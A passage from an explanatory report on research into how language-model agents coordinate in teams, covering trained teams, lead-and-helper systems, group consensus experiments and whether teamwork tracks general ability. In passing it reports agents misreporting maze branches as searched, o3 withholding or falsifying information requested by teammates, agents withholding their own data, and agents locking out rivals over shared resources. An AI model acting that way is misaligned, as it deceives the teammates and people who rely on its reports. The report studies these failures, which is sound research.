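The agents' instructions explained how to keep track of who had sent what and included a sample message to the whole team, so the agents didn't have to invent a method. The model learned to follow those instructions reliably. Early on, about half of the teams had an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, each agent sent exactly one message to everyone. The agents had also cut their first stretch of reasoning to about 65 words, so they sent their numbers before any message could interrupt them. In most of the remaining failures, an agent had received every number but got one wrong in its final list.

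Agents trained by imitation had the same number of attempts to learn from. But they learned to copy everything that successful teams did, including sending redundant messages, and saw no failed teams to show them what to avoid. They continued to send most of their messages to one teammate at a time. Another small Qwen model had also failed to learn to plan by copying correct Sokoban solutions.

The rise from 1.6% to 93% is strong evidence that training can produce this kind of coordination, because the underlying model stayed the same. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters, so coordinating doesn't require much general ability, at least when the task is this simple and the instructions explain it.

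### Why individual rewards taught silence

An agent's number is useful only to its teammates. If each agent is rewarded only for its own list, all four do better when everyone shares, but no agent gains by sharing its own number. Economists call this a public goods problem.

Late in this version of the training, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. But teams with a silent member succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams. Training therefore reinforced silence even though silence hurt the team. More and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and some never sent theirs. In about three quarters of the failed teams, at least one agent had sent nothing.

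The silent agents showed little sign of deliberate selfishness. Only about 1% of their reasoning passages mentioned reward or credit, and 47% contained a plan to send the number. In Yadav and colleagues' game, by contrast, o3 wrote about using information to bargain. Untrained groups that withhold facts may therefore simply have learned habits that work for an agent on its own.

### Searching a maze together

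In the second task, a single agent can succeed, but teammates can save each other time. Each agent explores its own copy of a maze with 391 rooms and 27 possible exits, only one of which is real. The maze branches three ways at every junction. The shortest route takes 30 moves, and a complete search can take 780, which is usually more than one agent can make. Agents can avoid repeating each other's work by announcing which branch they will take and reporting the ones they have finished.

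Jha and colleagues used a slightly larger model here, with 1.7 billion parameters. They first trained it to copy a program that explored smaller mazes. The team version of this program also sent messages. They then used reinforcement learning, giving agents trained alone the same number of attempts as agents trained in teams.

| Four agents | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| With messages, shared reward (s³) | 85% | 90% |
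| With messages, individual rewards | 85% | 91% |
| Without messages, shared reward | 70% | 70% |
| Trained and tested separately, best of four | 82% | 80% |

Most of the skill came from the demonstrations. Without them, the success rate was only 14% for s³ teams and 15% for separate agents. Reinforcement learning added about 5 points to the s³ teams' success rate, compared with 92 points in the number task.

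Teams that could exchange messages had nearly 50% less overlap in the rooms their members explored than teams that couldn't. But the teams without messages had unusually high overlap, because their agents tended to take the first door on the list. Agents trained alone spread almost evenly over the first three doors by chance. This difference is probably why four separate agents found the exit more often than a team that couldn't communicate.

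The fairer comparison is therefore with the best of four separate agents, which s³ beat by 9.4 points. That lead was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With six agents on each side, s³ led by 7.3 points, which was significant. With eight or more, the lead disappeared because separate agents nearly always found the exit anyway. After team training, an s³ agent working alone did about 8 points worse than an agent trained alone.

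Individual rewards did no harm in the maze. Jha and colleagues explain that an agent can use its teammates' reports to reach the exit and earn its own reward. This explains why agents read reports but not why they sent them, since only the first agent to reach the exit was rewarded. The agents had probably learned to send reports from the demonstrations, and the later training didn't strongly discourage it.

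The trained teams still wasted some effort. All four agents announced a branch before reading anyone else's announcement, and 40% of these first claims repeated a teammate's, about as many as if the four had chosen among three doors at random. Later claims repeated a teammate's only 14% of the time. Some agents also reported that a branch was empty without searching all of it. Teams succeeded 61% of the time when a member had read a false report about the branch containing the exit, compared with 89% otherwise.

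### Why larger teams are harder

In the number task, an agent needs a number from every teammate. Suppose each transfer succeeds with probability q, where a transfer includes sending the number, reading it and recording it correctly. In a team of N, one agent receives everything with probability

q^(N−1).

| Success rate of each transfer | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 48% | 21% |
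| 95% | 86% | 70% | 46% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% |

Sixteen agents need each transfer to be about 99% reliable to do as well as four agents with 95% reliability, so each transfer has to fail only a fifth as often. The team can do better than the formula suggests because it needs only one member's list to be correct, but its chance of success is at most N × q^(N−1). If only 70% of transfers succeed, a team of sixteen succeeds at most 7.6% of the time, however good its members are at sorting.

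Jha and colleagues tested the trained agents in teams of up to sixteen without training them further. The success rate fell from 93% with four agents, the team size used in training, to about 55% with eight and about 18% with twelve, and every method did poorly with sixteen. The headline result is that teams of eight solved over 25 times as many problems as the best alternative, imitation, which solved about 2%.

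This drop is much steeper than a fixed q would produce. A 93% success rate for one recipient among four agents corresponds to a q of about 97.7%, which would give 85% with eight agents and 77% with twelve. The transfers themselves must therefore have become less reliable. One likely reason is that the number of messages grows from 12 with four agents to 240 with sixteen, if everyone messages everyone once. An agent that has only waited for three senders must also learn to wait for fifteen.

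The study covers two simple tasks and two small models, with only one training run for each method. The repeated tests show how much the same trained model's results vary between attempts, but a second training run might produce a model that performs differently. That possibility matters little for the gap between 93% and 35%, but another run could easily change the modest differences in the maze.

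### A trained lead agent in Kimi K2.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided part of the credit problem by training only the lead agent. According to its announcement of the open model Kimi K2.5, the lead agent learns to divide a task among up to 100 helpers, while the helpers' own model stays frozen. The Prompt Engineering Guide explains that the helpers are frozen because a correct final answer doesn't mean that every helper did its part well. Since the helpers aren't trained, there is no need to work out which of them deserves credit.

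At first, a lead agent may learn to do everything itself, because that is easier than delegating. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse". It therefore adds a bonus for creating helpers. A bonus like that could teach the lead to create dozens of helpers with nothing useful to do, so there is another bonus for the share of assigned jobs that helpers finish. The full reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf,

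where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so in the end only the result counts.

Moonshot also counts steps in a way that favours dividing the work well. It adds the lead agent's steps to those of the slowest helper at each stage, since the helpers run at the same time. If the lead takes 2 steps and its three helpers take 10, 12 and 30, the count is 32, although the agents took 54 steps in total. Splitting the 30-step job into two jobs of 15 steps would reduce the count to 17, while splitting the 10-step job would leave it at 32.

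According to Moonshot, this lead agent finishes large searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. That comparison doesn't show how much the training helped, because an untrained lead agent with helpers might also be faster than one agent. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists a higher limit of 300 helpers for the newer Kimi K2.6 but reports the same maximum speed-up.

*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test of lead agents, measured how many helpers each agent kept running at once and how much time this saved compared with doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. A lead agent can create many helpers and still leave them waiting for each other or repeating work. The test doesn't show whether training caused the difference, since Zhang found no statement in Anthropic's public material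 on Claude Code about whether the company trains its models to coordinate.

Another system, Avalon-M1, has a chief executive agent that hires up to eight specialists, and it trains the whole organisation with a shared reward. Jha and colleagues report that a single agent allowed to reason for longer, with the same number of tokens as the full system, achieved about three fifths of the system's gain. Extra computation could therefore explain much of the improvement.

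### What OpenAI has said about its training

In interviews described by Understanding AI, Brown said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals together. He called this kind of behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". During the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams without being asked. Given this training, the incident doesn't show that teamwork appears without training.

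Brown attributed the progress mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and didn't say what had changed in the training. Greater ability and multi-agent training could both have contributed, and a stronger model may learn more from the same training. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same model with and without multi-agent training, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to the company's 10,000-agent effort on the Navier–Stokes problem.

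Evidence on very large teams seems limited, even inside the company. In the podcast interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown said there isn't yet very good science on how teams perform at that scale. He also said a team reasons less efficiently than a single agent because no member has all the context.

Small experiments are now cheap enough for others to repeat. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to building swarms and training agents to communicate, includes an example that takes about five hours on two high-end AI chips and costs roughly $50. At that price, researchers could train the same small team many times to see how much the results depend on luck.

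## Whether these skills rise with general ability across models

Training can improve a model's teamwork without changing its general ability, but teamwork might also improve as models become more capable overall. To test this, researchers need a measure of general ability and results from many models on the same team tasks.

### How researchers extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability explains this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests.

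A small example with invented scores shows how the method works. The numbers in brackets are standardised scores.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (−1.34) | 40 (−0.45) | 60 (−1.34) | −1.82 |
| B | 40 (−0.45) | 30 (−1.34) | 70 (−0.45) | −1.28 |
| C | 60 (+0.45) | 50 (+0.45) | 90 (+1.34) | +1.28 |
| D | 80 (+1.34) | 60 (+1.34) | 80 (+0.45) | +1.82 |

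1. Subtract each test's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. Every test then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Here it is 0.8 between maths and coding, 0.8 between maths and knowledge, and 0.6 between coding and knowledge.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of the standardised scores vary as much as possible between models, while the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for each of the others. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and it serves as the general score.
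4. Compare variances. The three standardised tests have a total variance of 3 and the general score has a variance of 2.47, so the general factor accounts for 82% of the variance.

If K tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the share is simply

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If the researchers added a teamwork test whose results were unrelated to the other three, its weight on the general factor would be zero, but the factor would still account for 62% of the total variance (2.47/4). A strong general factor therefore doesn't show that every skill depends on it. Researchers have to include teamwork among the tests to learn whether it does.

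### What the analyses of real models found

Analyses of real models usually find one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that this factor accounted for 66% of the variance on 12 tests, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people. Ilić and Gignac warned that their tests were unusually similar, which may have inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

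The research group Epoch AI used a wider range of tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The index estimates each model's ability together with each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

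In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor accounts for only about half of the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. Models that are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced maths score high on a second factor, which is much weaker and only borderline significant. The models that score highest on it are all Claude models. The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers include. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, another group found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

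Few of these analyses cover planning, and none of the tests they highlight involves teamwork. Krakauer's main analysis covers general knowledge, two maths tests, coding and science. Epoch's data include single-agent tasks that require planning, such as building a factory in the game Factorio and doing office work in a simulated company. Those two tests have some of the largest weights on the second factor but are not among the 12 with the largest weights on the general factor. This could mean that long agent tasks draw on something besides general ability. But Epoch estimated missing scores from those of similar models, so the weights of rarely used tests are uncertain.

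Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence that planning itself isn't a single skill. They identified two planning abilities in small open models, and only one rose much with model size.

### Why a shared trend can look like a shared cause

Two skills can rise together over the years even if neither depends on the other. Suppose developers improve maths and teamwork separately, so that each year's models are better at both. Among models from the same year, the two scores are unrelated. If yearly progress spreads both scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and differences between models of the same year add a standard deviation of 10, the correlation across all years is

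20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8.

Epoch AI warns about this effect. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models released from 2019 to 2025, and models released that many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

For 19 models with scores on all five tests, release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test. Krakauer tried to remove this trend by subtracting the score that each model's release date predicted and repeating the analysis on what was left. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of it remained. The average correlation between tests was then 0.71, and the formula for equal correlations also gives 77% at that value.

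This doesn't establish a common cause either. Two models released in the same month can differ greatly in how much computation their developers used for training, and a developer with more money can improve many unrelated skills at once. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately, but the scores rise together because customers want all of the skills. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch takes the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths.

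Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers didn't prepare them for, to see whether the results still follow the general factor. Team tasks are a reasonable choice, at least for models from 2023 to 2025, when most training had models work alone.

### How large a group can agree

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) tests different models on the same group task. The agents choose between two options with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At first, half of the group supports each. On each turn, the harness picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and nobody tells them to agree or rewards them for it. The group has an average of ten turns per agent to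 reach agreement.

The researchers describe each model's behaviour with one number, the majority force β. If m is an option's lead, meaning its supporters minus its opponents as a share of the group, an agent chooses that option with probability

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)].

When β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. Suppose that 60% of the group supports k, so m is 0.2. With β = 0.5, an agent chooses k 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 3, which is above the dividing line of β = 1, it chooses k 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

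Complete agreement takes a stronger pull, because in a large group someone will usually choose differently by chance. Once everyone else supports k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. That number falls below one when

β > ½ × ln N.

The threshold rises with group size, from about 1.7 for 30 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows. The largest group that can reliably agree is the one at which β equals the threshold.

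| Model | Largest group that can agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A steady rise in β could therefore take groups from never agreeing to always agreeing, much as a steady fall in failure rates can make success on long tasks seem sudden.

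*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.75 between the size limit and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. De Marzo and colleagues measured the effect of group size for at most nine models, so the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9. The pattern also has a large exception. GPT-4o came out slightly later than GPT-4 Turbo, but its limit was less than a tenth as high.

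Stronger models may simply be better at reading a long list and seeing which option leads. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to this kind of perception. If that is right, general ability helps these groups agree without any special social skill. But when De Marzo and colleagues gave the models simple counting tasks, they found no major differences between models or between short and long lists. They think the social setting matters too.

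### Why agreement is not yet cooperation

Agents in this experiment can't be wrong, and they have nothing to contribute and no work to divide. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the experiment had found only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation and hadn't shown that agents can handle complex joint work.

A stronger pull towards the majority can also do harm when one option is better. In a hidden profile, the member with the decisive fact may face three others who all favour the wrong answer. If it followed the formula with β = 3, it would join them 99.8% of the time. Real agents can weigh reasons as well as votes, so the formula doesn't predict how they would behave in this case.

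Agents find it much harder to agree under other rules. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents had to settle on a number, and all of them exchanged messages at the same time. None had a reason to prefer one number over another. They did not reliably agree even when no agent was trying to disrupt the group, and larger groups did worse. In most failures, the agents ran out of time or got stuck. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only two options and changed their choices one at a time, which gave each agent a stable majority to follow. Taking turns had also prevented most deadlocks among the dining philosophers.

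### A guessing game that punishes identical choices

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests groups of ten agents on a task they can solve only if they act differently from one another. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

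Suppose the target is 52. If all ten agents say 5, the total is 50 and they hear "too low". If they all then say 6, the total is 60 and they hear "too high". Identical agents can go back and forth like this forever. They need a combination such as two agents saying 6 and eight saying 5, but they have no way to decide who says which.

Riedl ran the game with ordinary instructions, with a different invented personality for each agent, and with those personalities plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The table shows how often groups found the target. Each figure is based on 100 groups.

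| Model | Ordinary instructions | Personalities | Personalities and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |

The smallest model did far worse than the others, so the game seems to require a minimum level of general ability. Above that level, the differences between models were no larger than the effect of the instructions. Giving the agents personalities raised Qwen3's success by 20 points, probably because otherwise identical agents then had a reason to choose differently. The particular personalities a group received made no measurable difference.

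Extra reasoning could hinder the agents. Qwen3 agents sometimes noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, concluded that the task was impossible, and reread the instructions repeatedly. They often recognised that the group was going back and forth but couldn't settle on a guess without knowing what the others would do. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it, so Qwen3 got its results with some help.

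He also tested how well agents' choices fitted together in 600 groups running GPT-4.1. Agents instructed to think about others kept more consistent roles. The guesses of any three agents together helped predict the group's next error only when agents had this instruction. However, the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions, so better-organised behaviour inside a group doesn't necessarily produce better results.

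### Collective intelligence in human groups

Psychologists have asked whether some human groups are better than others across many kinds of task, as some individuals are. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups a range of tasks and extracted a general factor from the groups' scores. *Superminds Test* (2026) summarises the result: this factor predicted performance across the tasks, and it depended more on members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on their individual ability.

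If the same were true of AI agents, a developer could make every member of a team more able without improving the team much. But the human finding is disputed. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies in which members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. That year Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson also re-examined published data and argued that the data gave little support for a single group factor.

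Researchers would have to give the same varied set of team tasks to groups running many different models to look for such a factor in AI agents. De Marzo and Riedl each used one task. Researchers can't easily combine results from different studies instead, because those studies tested different models under different rules.

### What changed in each case

The table collects results from the earlier cases. Its last column compares the same model with and without a change in training, instructions or organisation.

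| Case | Rose with stronger models | Did not clearly rise | Changed by training or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning puzzles | Problems solved out of 360: 20 for GPT-4.1, 205 for GPT-5 | Working out which states can be reached, in small open models | A planner raised GPT-5.4 from 33% to 100% on renamed Blocksworld |
| Long tasks and reliability | Time horizon: about an hour in March 2025, up to 27 hours in November 2026 | How fast the failure rate falls during a task | Clearer instructions raised GPT-5 from 45% to 58% on three successes out of three |
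| Lead agent with helpers | Scores of both single agents and teams | The gain from adding helpers | Helpers raised finance scores from 35% to 63% and cut Minecraft scores from 57% to 28% |
| Shared codebases | Peers' deficit against one agent shrank from 20 points (GPT-5) to 5 (GPT-5.5) | Opus 4.8 pairs still failed most requests that changed the same code | A lead agent that merged the code raised GPT-5.5 from 51% to 62% |
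| Divided information | Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly 85% of the time, other Claude models 17–36% | Size and solo accuracy didn't predict group accuracy across 15 models | Stating all facts at the start raised GPT-4.1 from 4% to 93% |
| Free help | No clear trend | o3 reached 17% of the best result, the weaker o3-mini 50% | A small bonus raised o3 to 49% |
| Poker | Losses per 100 hands fell from 136 big blinds (GPT-4) to 16 (GPT-5.3) | Rank at one game didn't predict rank at another | Expert advice cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 |
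| Conflicts over shared resources | Truces, which ended 98% of Mythos 5 runs | Mythos agents often locked out rivals first | Extra instructions cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlocks from 90% to zero |
| Large groups | Software flaws found by a swarm: 41 for Opus 4.8, 266 for Mythos Preview | Teams helped DeepSeek less often than the weaker Qwen | Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks tested |
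| Trained teams | Not tested | Not tested | Shared rewards raised a tiny model from 1.6% to 93% |

Stronger models usually got higher scores, whether they worked alone or in teams. The advantage of a team over one agent didn't rise in the same way, and neither did agents' willingness to share information or refrain from using force. A team's advantage can shrink without its teamwork getting worse, because a very able agent leaves its helpers less to add. Kim and colleagues published *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

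The last column is better evidence of cause than the others because the model stayed the same. Its large numbers may not be typical, though, because researchers look for remedies where agents do badly, and those cases have more room for improvement than most.

### The case that general progress is enough

In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said he now thinks that sufficiently capable models develop a theory of mind, an understanding that others have motives and act on them, "implicitly with scale". He had once assumed that developers would have to build in an explicit model of other agents.

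Several results fit this view. Stronger models could reach agreement in larger groups, the smallest model in Riedl's game nearly always failed, and pairs of GPT-5.5 agents came close to matching a single agent on shared code. The truces between agents running Mythos 5 also required some understanding of other agents' goals.

However, a model can understand other agents without cooperating well with them. Anthropic reports that all the models it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". In Riedl's game, GPT-4.1 agents made choices that fit together better when the instructions told them to think about the others, which suggests they weren't already doing so.

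Brown objected mainly to hand-designed methods that don't improve with more computation, not to all work on coordination. General training on team tasks would fit his view. At the time of the interview, he was on an OpenAI team that studied cooperation and competition between agents, and the company has since trained some models alongside others.

### The case for separate work on coordination

Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour by individual agents naturally leads to coordination. It recommends that developers train agents in environments with social pressures like those that shaped human cooperation, and redesign shared systems for users that can copy and improve themselves. People rely on reputation, courts and colleagues who remember them, but agents mostly have no equivalent.

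Yadav and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a game in which helping has no downside for the helper. Models' scores in the game barely correlated with their general ratings. The weaker o3-mini answered 95% of requests for information truthfully, compared with 60% for o3. o3 played almost perfectly when the harness answered requests for it, so greater competence alone would not have fixed its main problem.

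These results show that an able model can be a poor teammate, but they are weaker evidence that future models will be. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and newer models improved greatly in some of Anthropic's own experiments. Mythos 5 did far better than its predecessors on hidden profiles, and Sonnet 5 was the first of five models to both share files and merge most of its code. These improvements support Anthropic's conclusion if it trained the models for teamwork and count against it if it didn't, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained either model this way.

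The success of a remedy doesn't show whether these skills rise with general ability either, because a later model might state all its facts at the start without being told to. The remedies do show that developers needn't wait for such a model. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI predicts that models trained to create and coordinate copies of themselves will gradually replace the fixed roles that developers now write by hand.

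### General ability that comes from teams

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that teamwork may produce general ability, the reverse of the relationship discussed so far. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. The agents might form an organisation like a company, or trade in a market where prices carry information between them.

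A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose one agent specialises in maths, another in coding and a third in law. Each succeeds at 90% of tasks in its own field and 20% in the others, so each averages 43% across all three. A dispatcher sends every task to one of them and picks the right specialist with probability q. The group's success rate is

0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7 × q.

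When the dispatcher chooses correctly 90% of the time, the group succeeds at 83% of tasks, nearly twice the average of any member, but it does no better than one member when the dispatcher chooses at random. The group's general ability therefore depends on how well it is organised, and testing its members one at a time would miss most of that ability.

Brown has made a related argument by comparing today's models to cavemen. Stone Age humans had much the same brains as humans today, he said, but billions of people have since built a civilisation by cooperating and competing. He expects large numbers of agents working together over a long time to achieve far more than today's models.

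So far, though, the field has been dominated by models that at least try to do everything, according to Epoch AI. Most of the teams in the experiments above were copies of one such model. Copies have the same strengths and weaknesses, so a dispatcher would gain nothing by choosing between them. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem also ran on a single, very capable model, and Brown gave the model most of the credit.

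The patchwork idea is a forecast. A fair test would check whether a team of narrower agents beats each of its members across many unrelated tasks. The budgets would also have to match, as in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), which compares each group with the same agents working separately. The test should also include one general model with the same budget, since a customer could buy that instead.
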